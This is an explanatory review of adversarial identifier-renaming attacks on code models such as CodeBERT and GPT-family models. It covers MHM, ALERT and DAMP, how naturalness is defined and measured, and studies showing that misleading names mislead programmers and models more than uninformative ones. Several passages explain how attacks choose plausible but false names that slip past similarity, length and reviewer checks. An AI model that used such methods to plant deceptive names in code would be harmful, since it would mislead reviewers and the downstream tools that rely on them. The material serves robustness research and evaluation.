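# Naturalness constraints on adversarial source code and human judgments of renamed variables

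## Renaming variables to change a code model's answer

Adversarial renaming changes a machine-learning model's answer about a program by changing only identifiers, the names programmers give to variables, functions and other program elements. A variable's name normally does not affect what the program computes, but a model trained on source code receives the names as part of its input, and they can affect its answer. Since about 2019, researchers have written search procedures to find names that make the model under attack, called the victim model, change a right answer to a wrong one. A rewritten program is an adversarial example if it behaves exactly like the original but makes the victim model answer wrongly.

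These procedures find many names that no programmer would write. Researchers have therefore required naturalness, meaning roughly that the rewritten program should still look like code a person could plausibly have written, and have asked developers to judge whether it does. How much this requirement hinders an attacker depends a good deal on the task, the model under attack and how one counts successes.

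### Three tasks

A code model is a neural network that takes program text as input. Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to fill in or continue text from a large collection of public code. In fine-tuning, it learns a single task from labelled examples. Three tasks recur in the experiments on renaming.

In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a single function contains a security flaw. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, used 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Even after fine-tuning, CodeBERT, a widely used pre-trained model, labelled only 63.76% of the test functions correctly.

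Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The same model was right on 96.97% of pairs of Java methods from BigCloneBench, a standard collection.

In code summarization, the model writes a short English description of a function, so there is no fixed set of answers. The experimenter compares the description with a reference description, usually with BLEU, a score for how many word sequences the two texts share.

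### Why behaviour stays the same and the answer may not

A local variable exists only inside the function that defines it. The compiler or interpreter uses its name only to work out which mentions refer to the same variable. If every mention gets the same new name, and nothing else in the function already has that name, the mentions still refer to the same variable and the program performs the same operations on the same values. This would fail if only some of the mentions were renamed, or if the name belonged to a library function, which is defined elsewhere under the old name.

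Attack tools therefore strictly limit what they rename. Yang and colleagues' tool renames only local variables defined within the given code, chooses new names that don't already occur in it, and skips any variable that shares its name with a field of a data structure. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) also excludes programs in which a name can affect what the program looks up while running or how it interacts with outside code.

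A model such as CodeBERT first splits the program text into tokens, and it splits an unfamiliar name into several. The variable index2dict, for example, becomes "index", "2" and "dict". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and computes its answer from all of them together, so two programs that differ only in their variable names can get different answers.

Training also encourages the network to rely on names, because in ordinary code they are good evidence of what the code does. A function full of variables called "sorted" and "swap" probably sorts something. Shen and colleagues accept that using this evidence is expected and often helpful. Problems arise when the names are missing or contradict the code, and their severity depends on what other evidence the model has. Shen and colleagues asked three large language models for the type of a variable (whether it held a number,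 a list and so on) in 317 cases where the surrounding code already determined the answer. Renaming just that variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points in either direction, and no change from the original names was statistically significant. Whether a function is secure is harder to work out from the code.

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes DAMP, an early attack that uses the victim model's gradients (how its output shifts as its input changes). DAMP renamed the variable "array" to "ttypes" in a Java sorting function, which made the model code2vec label the function "contains" instead of "sort".

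### One function, two attacks

Yang and colleagues give an example small enough to follow in full. It comes from their vulnerability data:

```
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

The function takes a pointer to a `Buffer` structure and returns whether its `offset` field is zero. A victim model fine-tuned from CodeBERT classified the function correctly. Two attacks then renamed the variable `buffer`, which occurs once in the function's first line and once in its body. One changed it to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` and the other to `queue`. Either change alone made the model's answer wrong.

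The function still checks whether the same field is zero, and the word "buffer" still appears in the names of the function and the type. The renaming therefore removes very little information, but the model still fails. In the case of qmp_async_cmd_handler, the length of the name may contribute, since Yang and colleagues point out that a very long name breaks into many tokens and can shift the output for that reason alone. Length doesn't explain the failure with "queue", which is a short name.

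The two versions read very differently to a programmer. A queue might well have an offset or be empty, but a command handler is code that responds to commands, so it makes little sense to ask whether its offset is zero. A strict reviewer could still object that a Buffer need not be a queue, which suggests that "natural" needs a more careful definition.

The first of the two names came from MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), an attack that Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (2020). In each round, MHM picks one of the program's own identifiers at random, draws a replacement at random from a fixed vocabulary, and queries the victim model for the probability it now gives the correct answer. If that probability has dropped, MHM keeps the new name. If it has risen, MHM sometimes still keeps the name,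 with a probability equal to the new chance of error divided by the old one. For example, a name that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance of error, so MHM keeps it half the time. The attacker needs only the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues write that they treat all possible identifiers equally and make no attempt to prefer a close variant such as "cnt" for "count". The victim models classified programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve, and MHM succeeded against 71.3% of the programs with one model and 92.1% with another.

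### Attack success rate

Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of attacked programs for which the attack finds an adversarial example, counting only programs the victim model handled correctly before the attack.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions, and the victim model labels 640 of them correctly. The other 360 are excluded from the attack's success rate because the model already mislabels them. Suppose another 40 are excluded because they have no local variable to rename. If the attack finds an adversarial example for 300 of the remaining 600, its success rate is 50%, while the model's accuracy on the whole test set falls from 64% to 34%.

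The same attack can have very different success rates on different datasets for the same task. Yang and colleagues' attack, ALERT, succeeded against 53.62% of the functions that CodeBERT had classified correctly in the FFmpeg and QEMU data. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) ran ALERT against CodeBERT on a Java vulnerability test suite, where the model was right 98.70% of the time, and the attack succeeded in only 4.23% of cases. The two datasets differ in language and in the kind of code they contain, so the gap has no single explanation. But CodeBERT was right only 64% of the time on the FFmpeg and QEMU data, so it probably got many of its right answers there by a narrow margin, and a small change can flip those. Success rates are comparable only when the victim model, data and search effort match. An attacker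 who can query the model more often has more chances to find a name that works, and Du and colleagues found that attacks with higher success rates generally used more queries. The MHM attack needed about 1,600 queries per program on average.

Attack success is harder to interpret for summarization because there is no label to flip. Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the BLEU score of the new summary against the reference fell to 0. By that rule, MHM succeeded against CodeBERT on 93.80% of the programs. But BLEU measures shared wording, so a good summary in different words can score very low, and CodeBERT averaged only 18.75 out of 100 before any attack. Some of the successes may therefore be changes of phrasing, so the figure is not comparable to the rate at which attacks cause wrong verdicts about security flaws.

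### The machine that runs code and the people who read it

The demand for naturalness grew out of the observation that code is written for people as well as computers. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes a program as having two channels. One specifies what the computer should execute, and the other consists of identifiers and comments, which help people understand the code but don't affect execution. In the paper's example, a reader who trusts the name of a function called quicksort doesn't have to step through the algorithm. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) traces the idea to Donald Knuth, who in 1984 urged programmers to concentrate on explaining to other people what they want the computer to do.

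A code model is a machine, but unlike a compiler it processes variable names as words, so renaming variables can change its answer. *CodeAttack* (2022), another attack, accordingly describes pre-trained models of code as operating in the natural channel.

Attacks such as MHM guaranteed only that the changed program would behave the same as the original. In image research, where adversarial examples first became well known, attackers usually also have to keep the change to each pixel small enough that a person sees the same picture. Code has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness, because anyone reading the code can see a new name. For the attack to go unnoticed, the name has to seem like a reasonable choice.

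Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that an adversarial example should preserve meaning both for the computers that run the code and for the people who read it. They noted that people review code before it enters a project, and cited an earlier study of Eclipse and Mozilla that attributed 21.7% of patch rejections to bad identifier names or breaches of coding convention. A reviewer might therefore reject code in which a variable has been renamed to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. To produce more natural names, their attack, ALERT, chooses from the suggestions of a pre-trained language model. Developers in their study rated its output as more natural than MHM's.

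A second argument from the same year concerns the validity of the test rather than stealth. According to Du and colleagues, the paper on ACCENT, an attack on code summarization, raises the concern that if the new identifiers differ greatly from the old ones, people will say the summary should differ too. On this view, an unnatural name makes it unclear whether the model's new answer is wrong. The concern has some force for summaries, which describe a program partly in its author's vocabulary, but much less for vulnerability detection, because renaming variables doesn't remove a flaw. Papers on naturalness often conflate the requirement that a name keep the old meaning with the stealth requirement that a reviewer would let it through.

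### Which models the experiments attacked

Most of the evidence comes from small models that appeared in 2020 and 2021. Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses information on how values flow between variables. Du and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and two models designed for text generation, CodeGPT and PLBART. A review of the field, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), lists CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT as targets of many attacks, often with CodeT5, a model of the same generation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) also notes that earlier work concentrated on these older models. Success rates quoted here are for models of this kind unless they are labeled as results on large language models.

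Renaming can also reduce newer models' accuracy, but the evidence comes from random names rather than a search for names that cause errors. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave 14 models short Python functions and asked for the exact output on a given input. They then replaced all the identifiers with names drawn at random from popular Python projects, favouring common ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell slightly, from 99.24% to 98.37%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to 75.75%.

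GPT-5.2's accuracy fell about as much when Spiess and colleagues rearranged the code but kept the names as it did after renaming, and nearly as much when they changed only the input, so it would be rash to attribute the drop to names. A longer prompt that told the model to track types and exceptions cut its accuracy on the unmodified programs to 76.17%. The near-perfect starting score seems fragile, and renaming was one of several changes that lowered it.

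## What it means for a renamed variable to look natural

Most programmers would readily choose `queue` over `qmp_async_cmd_handler` as a replacement for `buffer`. Other cases are harder, partly because papers on adversarial renaming use "natural" for at least five properties. A new name can be predictable to a language model, close in meaning to the old name, suited to the variable's role, conventional and readable, or unlikely to make a reader suspicious. An attack's names can have one of these properties and lack another, so readers can't learn much from a claim that the names are natural unless they know which property it refers to.

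### Five properties of a name

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, print a short Java method that helps to tell the properties apart:

```
public static long safeMultiply(long val1, int val2) {
    long total = val1 * val2;
    return total;
}
```

The example given of an unnatural change is renaming `val1` to `b5saeqw1`, and the new name is bad in all five ways. Milder changes to the same method are more instructive.

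A name is predictable if a language model gives it a high probability in the places where it occurs, given the surrounding code. That probability depends on the model and the code it was trained on, and someone has to choose how high is high enough. `result` would probably be a predictable replacement for `total`, because programmers very often use `result` for a value they are about to return, even though the two words don't mean the same thing.

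The old and new names are close in meaning if a programmer who saw only the names would think they describe the same thing. By that test, `sum` is close to `total`, but `sum` is still wrong here because the method multiplies.

A name suits a variable's role if it correctly describes what the variable holds or does in the program, regardless of the old name. Here `product` suits the role better than `total` did, so an attacker who kept the new name close to `total` would preserve a small inaccuracy. A suitable name can also be hard to predict. For example, `multiplicand` is the textbook word for what `val1` holds, but programmers rarely use it in code.

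A name is conventional and readable if it follows the naming rules of the language and the project and leaves the code at least as easy to read as before. Java variables normally begin with a lower-case letter, so `Product` breaks the convention even when the variable holds a product. The name `sum` would be conventional and readable for the same variable, but it would describe the value incorrectly.

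A name is unsuspicious if someone reading the program during ordinary work, unaware that anyone has changed it, would not notice the name. This depends on the reader and what they can see. Renaming `val1` to `a` loses the little information the name conveyed, but few readers would stop at `a`. Nobody would notice `result` in a new file, but a reviewer might question it in a patch that is supposed to fix only a bug elsewhere, because the patch shows the old name beside the new one.

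### What papers measure instead

Yang and colleagues asked developers to rate a single statement, that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". A developer who thinks `queue` looks natural but doesn't mean the same thing as `buffer` has to give one rating for both judgments.

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, used a language model, GPT-4, instead of a person to rate naturalness. They asked it how relevant each new name is to its role in the program and whether the name looks like one an experienced programmer might use. GPT-4 gave a single score from 1 to 5 covering both questions.

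Other papers measure how much an attack changes the program. Du and colleagues compare the naturalness of attacks by the share of identifiers changed, the share of tokens changed, the similarity of the two programs, and the edit distance between them. But a small change can still look unnatural. In a successful run of their attack, `foundit` became `foundait` and the method name `doSomething` became `runNothing`. The attack chooses new names from the 30 candidates whose CodeBERT representations are most similar to the old name's, and Du and colleagues say this step guarantees naturalness. "Do" and "run" are near-synonyms, but changing "something" to "nothing" reverses the meaning.

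Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, require the new name to be similar to the old one and fewer than four characters longer or shorter. This rules out replacing `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which is 15 characters longer. Their candidate names come from real code, so somebody once chose each one, although usually for a different variable. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes an attack that prefers lexically similar names, roughly those that look alike on the page, on the grounds that this helps keep the program natural and readable.

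An attacker who hopes to get past a reviewer cares most about whether the code looks suspicious, and none of these procedures tests for that. Yefet and colleagues argue that renaming some variables goes unnoticed because those variables don't affect readability, but a variable that contributes little to a reader's understanding can still attract attention once its name is gibberish. In one of their own examples, `destination` becomes `scsqbhj`. Yang and colleagues' raters saw the original and rewritten code side by side with the changed variable highlighted, and Mu and colleagues' prompt told GPT-4 which of the two programs was adversarial, so neither evaluation can show whether an unwarned reader would have noticed anything.

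### Testing the properties on particular renamings

Four published changes and one invented one show how often the verdicts differ. The change from `buffer` to `queue` is Yang and colleagues' example. Le-Cong and colleagues list `data` to `d` as an example of a rule that shortens a name to its first letter. The invented change, `v` to `V`, affects only capitalization. The last two come from one program in Mu and colleagues' paper, in which an attacker changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and renamed the method `copy` to `create`, although the program also uses a related function called `copyof`.

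The verdicts in the table are judgments based on reading the names and the code that the papers print. They aren't measurements, and a programmer could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Change | Predictable | Close in meaning | Suited to role | Conventional and readable | Unsuspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer` → `queue` | Yes, a code model proposed it | Partly | Doubtful, since the type is still `Buffer` | Yes | Probably |
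| `data` → `d` | Depends on the code around it | Only if the reader guesses the word | Barely, it describes almost nothing | Permitted form, harder to read | Yes |
| `v` → `V` | Unlikely in Java | Usually, but not in mathematical code | As well as `v` did | Not in Java | Probably, may pass for a slip |
| `swapBlank` → `swapBlace` | Unlikely as a whole word | No | Half of it, "swap" survives | Correct capitals, but "Blace" is not a word | No, looks like a typing error |
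| `copy` → `create` | Probably | Partly | Too broad | Ordinary word, out of step with `copyof` | Only while `copyof` is out of sight |

No row passes in every column, including the one for `queue`, the main example from an attack designed to be natural. "Queue" might be the more informative word if the structure returns items in the order they arrived, but we can't tell from the function whether it does.

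The two changes in Mu and colleagues' program are unnatural in different ways. `swapBlace` differs from the original by two letters, and a reader would see at once that something is wrong, though most would suspect a typing error before an attack. `create` is a common method name, so a reader would object to it only after working out what the method does or spotting `copyof` nearby. A measure based on spelling would rate `swapBlace` as the better change, even though a reader is more likely to notice it. GPT-4 gave the program 2 out of 5 for both changes together, so its score doesn't show which was worse.

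The change to `V` is as small as a renaming can be, but in Java a lone capital usually stands for a type, and in numerical code `v` may be a vector and `V` a matrix. The name `data` says little about the variable in Le-Cong and colleagues' illustration, which holds the number 1, but the old name hardly described it either. Their companion example comes closest to meeting every criterion, since CodeBERT's suggestion replaces `list` with `arr`, a standard abbreviation of "array", for a variable that holds `[1, 2]`.

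### What four developers made of the word

Le-Cong and colleagues wanted to test program repair models, which propose fixes for bugs, on the kinds of variation that developers really produce, so they needed a definition of naturalness that people could apply. Before writing one, they interviewed four senior developers with between 6 and 22 years of experience, two of whom had since become researchers at the same university. The interviews were held over Zoom and averaged about 25 minutes. The interviewers asked which properties make a change to a program natural, and asked for examples and reasons. They also asked later interviewees whether they agreed with what earlier ones had proposed.

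Three of the four participants were unsure what "naturalness" meant. One said, "I am not sure about what is the naturalness". The sample was small and recruited partly through the participants' own contacts, but the finding should worry anyone who asks raters to use a scale from unnatural to natural without defining it.

Le-Cong and colleagues extracted 20 themes from the transcripts, and two of the researchers sorted these into four groups: eleven under coding convention, seven under readability, and one each under appropriateness and use of resources at run time. The two sorters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The team kept convention and readability, on which all the interviewees agreed, and dropped the other two groups because only one interviewee had mentioned them. They therefore define a rewrite that preserves behaviour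 as unnatural if it reduces the readability of the original code or breaks its conventions.

These criteria are an improvement on an undefined scale, and Le-Cong and colleagues later used them in a survey of ten other developers. But they explicitly cover only one of the five properties, and the most serious omission is whether the name describes the variable accurately. Renaming `total` to `sum` in `safeMultiply` breaks no convention and the method reads as smoothly as before, even though the variable holds a product.

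A false name arguably reduces readability because it makes the code harder to understand correctly, and one interviewee explained readability as how easily a person can understand the code. But raters can mark a name down for being false only if they notice that it is. A rater who has been misled will find the code easy to follow, so the most deceptive names are the most likely to pass.

The interviewees had raised the issue. Their themes include whether variable names suit their context, whether identifiers fit the problem the program addresses, and whether a structure's name is consistent with its content. These three were sorted under convention, and a fourth theme, the meaning of variable names, under readability. The themes then became two questions for raters, one about readability and one about conventions, and neither was about whether a name described its variable correctly.

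Both criteria also compare the new code with the old, so they judge the change rather than the resulting program. Renaming `data` to `d` arguably fails, while renaming `d` to `data` passes, although programmers write both versions every day. If the original name is bad, a bad replacement can also pass. This may not matter much for testing repair tools on everyday variation. It matters more for attacks, since a reviewer often sees the finished code without the original.

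### Predictable code and preferred code

"Natural" began as a statistical term in this field. According to Le-Cong and colleagues, Hindle and colleagues proposed that the code people write is mostly simple and rather repetitive. They tested this with n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it, and found that code is even more repetitive than human language. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, put the difference between Java and English at 3 to 4 bits per token. Each extra bit halves the probability a model assigns to a token, so the typical Java token is 8 to 16 times as probable as the typical English word.

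Code's rigid grammar doesn't account for the gap in predictability between code and English. Casalnuovo and colleagues report earlier work that removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and the equivalent function words from English. This left mostly identifiers in the code and nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English. The gap grew from 2–5 bits to 4–8 bits, depending on the language model. Programmers are free to invent names but mostly reuse existing ones, which is why a language model can guess them.

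None of this shows that people prefer code that a model can predict. Casalnuovo and colleagues tested that by asking people to choose between two equivalent lines of Java, such as `new byte[10 + length]` and `new byte[length + 10]`. One line in each pair came from a real project, and the other was a rewrite that swapped the two sides of a sum or product, flipped a comparison (so that `a <= b` became `b >= a`), or added or removed parentheses that made no difference. A 6-gram model trained on about 118 million tokens of Java scored how predictable each line was. For each of the four kinds of rewrite, the researchers chose roughly 20 cases where the rewrite most reduced predictability and 20 where it most increased it, for 160 pairs in total.

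The participants were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had first answered three questions about Java code correctly. Sixty completed the survey, with a median of 4.5 years of Java experience, and each judged 80 pairs of lines. They chose the line that was more predictable under the model 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice matched the model's on 80% of pairs with flipped comparisons, 67.5% with removed parentheses, 65% with swapped sums and products, and only 50% with added parentheses. Workers tended to prefer extra parentheses whether or not they made the line more predictable, presumably because parentheses make the order of operations easier to read.

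An agreement rate of 62% is modest, especially since the researchers had chosen the pairs on which the model's scores differed most. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary pairs. The estimated odds that a worker agreed with the model were 3.7 to 1 when it scored the line from the real project higher, but only 1.8 to 1 when it scored the rewrite higher. Casalnuovo and colleagues warn that this could be a problem for tools that use a model's predictions to guide rewriting. These tools include attacks that select names by their predictability, which rely on the model's scores for rewritten code, where the scores were a less reliable guide to workers' preferences.

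It is uncertain how far these results apply to variable names, because no pair in the survey changed a name. The survey also showed the two lines together, and someone who mildly prefers `length + 10` would hardly find `10 + length` suspicious on its own. Casalnuovo and colleagues did study renaming, but only by measuring the model's surprisal. They shuffled the existing names among a method's variables, so each name was still one the programmer had picked for that method but now belonged to the wrong variable. Shuffling among variables of the same type raised surprisal by a median of about 0.7 bits, and shuffling across types by about 1.7 bits. A 6-gram model can therefore detect misplaced names to some extent, but less well when the types match. The Mechanical Turk workers were not shown the shuffled methods, so it is unknown whether people would have found them more unnatural than the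 model's surprisal suggests.

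## Uninformative names and misleading names

Shuffling variable names, as Casalnuovo and colleagues did, gives a variable a name that describes a different one. Such a name can affect a reader or a model very differently from a random string, which contains no information about the variable.

An uninformative name, such as `v1` or a random string, doesn't describe what the variable does, so the reader has to work it out from the code. A name from another context, such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` for a buffer, carries information, but it is so far from the function's subject that most readers will see it doesn't belong. A misleading name looks ordinary but describes the variable incorrectly, and readers have no reason to doubt it until they check it against the code.

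### Three new names for one variable

This Python function returns the largest number in a list:

```
def scan(values):
    largest = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > largest:
            largest = v
    return largest
```

Given the list 4, 9, 2, the function starts with 4, replaces it with 9, keeps the 9 when it reaches 2, and returns 9. The function's own name is uninformative, so `largest` is the only word in the code that indicates its purpose.

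Renaming `largest` to `x7` clearly fails three of the five senses of naturalness: a language model would be unlikely to predict the new name, it doesn't mean what the old name meant, and it doesn't describe the variable's role. The new name breaks no Python naming rule, though it makes the code harder to read. It may not look suspicious either, because very short names are common. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues extracted variable names from 1,000 popular GitHub projects in five languages and found that programmers widely use several single letters besides the loop counter `i`. A reader might wonder whether there are variables named `x1` to `x6`, but `x7` doesn't misinform anyone about what the variable holds. The comparison on the fourth line still shows that the function keeps the greater value.

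The name `item` is mostly uninformative and slightly misleading. It is common and readable, and it is true in the weak sense that the variable always holds an item from the list. But programmers often use `item` for the element a loop is currently examining, which here is `v`, so someone who skims to `return item` could think the function returns the last element.

`smallest` is false, yet it does better than `x7` on most tests. It is correctly formed and as easy to read as `largest`. It is also predictable. A function that finds the smallest value would have the same lines with `<` in place of `>`, so a model that guesses a name from the surrounding tokens is given almost the same context for both words. This also helps `smallest` pass an automatic similarity test, since models such as CodeBERT learn to represent words from their contexts, and opposites appear in much the same contexts.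 `smallest` is only one character longer than `largest`, so a limit on length wouldn't exclude it either.

The name `smallest` doesn't mean the same as the old name and doesn't suit the variable's role. A similarity score can fail to detect the change in meaning, and a survey like Le-Cong and colleagues' can fail to detect the mismatch with the role. In six lines of code, a reader would probably notice the problem because `if v > smallest` looks odd, but in a long function that comparison may be far from the line where the reader relies on the name.

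Attacks can find short, familiar words that are false in this way. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a Java program in which a variable called `count` starts at 800 and ends as the smallest number of times any input number can be halved. Renaming it to `nil`, which means "no value" in several programming languages, made a model misidentify the programming problem the code solves.

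### Experiments with programmers

Uninformative names slow people down when they need to understand what code does. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in code whose names were letters, abbreviations or whole words, and the developers took longer when the names were shorter. In the web-based study reported in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers found a semantic defect (one that makes a program do the wrong thing) about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The advantage disappeared when they were looking for a syntax error, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for.

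Some of the evidence on misleading names arose by accident. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers at one Israeli company to explain six Java methods from widely used libraries. For each method, one group saw the original variable names. The other group began with single letters, then received the original names of either the parameters or the local variables, and finally the rest. Everyone saw `xxx` in place of the method's name. The researchers measured how long each developer took to reach a correct explanation.

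The original names helped a great deal with three of the methods. Developers who had the original names took 2 to 7 minutes to understand one of these, which finds the first place in a text where any of several strings occurs. Those who started with letters in place of the names took 12.5 to 22 minutes. Names also drew developers' attention to details in the code. In a method that reverses part of an array, everyone who started with letters overlooked the meaning of a "-1" until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

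The original names gave no significant advantage with the other three methods, and with two of them they seem to have done harm. `replaceChars` swaps individual characters in a text for others. Two of the four developers who saw its original names concluded that it replaces one string with another, while everyone who started with letters as names got it right. In `abbreviateMiddle`, which shortens a text by replacing its middle, the original programmer had named an integer `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another answered wrongly, but all those who started with letters succeeded.

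Avidan and Feitelson hadn't planted these names and realised how bad they were only after the experiment had started. The study therefore compares original names with letters, and has no separate condition for misleading names. The groups were tiny, and the developers who started with letters also saw the original names before the end. The name `targetSting` is false, because the variable holds a number. But `searchChars`, the parameter that misled people in `replaceChars`, does hold characters to search for. Its type is String, and readers took "chars" as a loose word for a string. An accurate name can therefore mislead, and checking that the name is true of the variable wouldn't catch it.

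In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested misleading variable names. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to work out the exact output of short Python and JavaScript functions on a given input, using only pencil and paper. Each of the 20 functions had five versions, and no student saw the same function twice. One version kept the original variable names, one had short uninformative names, and one had ordinary names borrowed from other programs. The other two also scrambled the order of execution.

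Students answered 40.5% of questions correctly with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with borrowed names. The difference between the last two is less than one answer in 121. The averages combine opposite results for the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% to 21% with uninformative names and 26% with borrowed ones. In Python, it rose from 38% to 53% and 50%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses, but each per-language percentage is based on only 47 to 67 answers about ten functions, and chance could explain much of the pattern.

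Students took about 140 seconds on average to answer with the original names and roughly a minute longer with either kind of renaming. In most versions, correct answers tended to come faster than wrong ones. With borrowed names, wrong answers tended to come faster in both languages, which would fit with some students trusting the names and answering quickly while others traced the code.

Nguyen and colleagues drew the borrowed names for each function at random from a single subject area. In a function that computes a sequence of numbers, `n` became `_lastNSecs` and the function's own name became `smoothArea`. These are closer to names from another context than to false names like `smallest`. Only the borrowed version had an invented function name, while the other versions used the neutral `myFunct`. How people cope with a plausible name that means the opposite of the truth remains largely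 untested.

### Removed names and borrowed names in language models

In June 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same 20 functions to seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Most did so badly on the original code that renaming could hardly make them worse. The two that did well write out their reasoning before answering, and borrowed names hurt both far more than uninformative ones did:

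| | Original names | Uninformative names | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Most of the drop was in JavaScript, where the DeepSeek model's score fell from 58% with uninformative names to 38% with borrowed ones. In Python, its score fell only from 70% to 65%. The models answered each question many times under different prompts, but each language had only ten functions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

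The same study tested whether borrowed names make models more confident in their wrong answers than uninformative names do, using a separate set of 50 functions and nine models. It measured confidence as the average log-probability a model assigned to the tokens of its response, scaled against the model's other responses. Wrong answers were more confident with borrowed names for 24 of the 50 functions and less confident for the other 26.

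Le, Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that misleading names trigger confident errors when the new names are far in meaning from the old ones and an unusually large share of the model's uncertainty falls on identifiers. Where both measures were in the top fifth, 10% of answers were wrong with high confidence, compared with 5% where both were in the bottom fifth. But the 10% represents only eight of 80 answers. Accuracy in that group was also low, at 21% against 32%, so the combination is worth testing again on more data.

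Shen and colleagues separated the effects of removed and false names more cleanly, and with larger models. They replaced a function's identifiers either with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` or with names from an unrelated donor program. In one test, the model had to choose between the correct description of the function and the donor's. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with the donor's names. Llama 3 70B scored 98.63% in the first two conditions and 73.27% in the third. Placeholders did not lower accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar text was not the problem. These models could identify the function without informative names, but the donor's names led them to the wrong description in about a quarter of cases.

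Code completion gave a similar result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 saw the beginning of a function and had to write the rest so that it passed the function's tests. It succeeded on 86% of problems with the original names, 89% with placeholders and 57% with donor names. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete a function meant to compute the average distance of numbers from their mean. With donor names such as `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted odd and even numbers, although the line above still divided a sum by a length. It completed the placeholder version correctly.

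Both experiments renamed functions as well as variables, and function names seem to matter more. Shen and colleagues changed one identifier at a time and scored the resulting summaries by their overlap with a reference. The average score was 16.8 after changing a function name, 18.5 after changing a parameter name and 19.0 after changing a local variable name. An attack that may rename only local variables can therefore do less to degrade a model's output.

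A model trained on code with unreliable names may learn to rely on names less. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced names with either random strings or shuffled real names, and trained a separate GraphCodeBERT model on each altered dataset. In clone detection, F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 94.87% to 92.64% when variables had random names and to 92.52% when they had shuffled ones. When functions and calls were renamed too, the gap was larger, with F1 at 86.77% for random names and 84.76% for shuffled ones. The misleading shuffled names were still slightly worse than random ones, but by much less than in experiments where the model had not been trained on altered names.

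Shen and colleagues' main experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen used small models, so the size of these effects may differ in current systems. Spiess and colleagues found that random common names barely affected Gemini 3 Pro, but they did not choose those names to contradict the code.

### Has a misled model made a mistake?

One can object that a model misled by a false name has reasoned sensibly. In ordinary code, a variable called `smallest` nearly always holds the smallest value, and a programmer in a hurry would assume the same. On this view, the attack shows only that the model reaches wrong conclusions when given false evidence, as anyone would.

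The objection is a good one for summarization, because a program's behaviour often doesn't determine its purpose. A function that multiplies two numbers might compute the area of a room or the price of an order. The first description is better if the parameters are named `width` and `height`, and the second if they are named `price` and `quantity`. If a model changes its summary when someone swaps these names, nobody could tell from the code that the new summary is wrong.

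*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Python class that implements Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game. After the researchers removed the names, GPT-4o gave a less useful but not false summary, which described updates to a grid and to neighbouring cells without mentioning any game.

How much renaming worsens a summary depends on what can be inferred from the rest of the code. On a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, renaming cut GPT-4o's score for class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On competition programs, where half the variable names have about two letters or fewer, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o graded its own summaries. The scores also pool several kinds of renaming, so they can't show whether misleading names did more harm than uninformative ones.

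Even in summarization, the objection applies only to what the function's behaviour doesn't determine. "Returns the smallest value in the list" is false of `scan`, whatever its variable is called. A good summary would say that the function returns the largest value and ideally point out the contradictory name.

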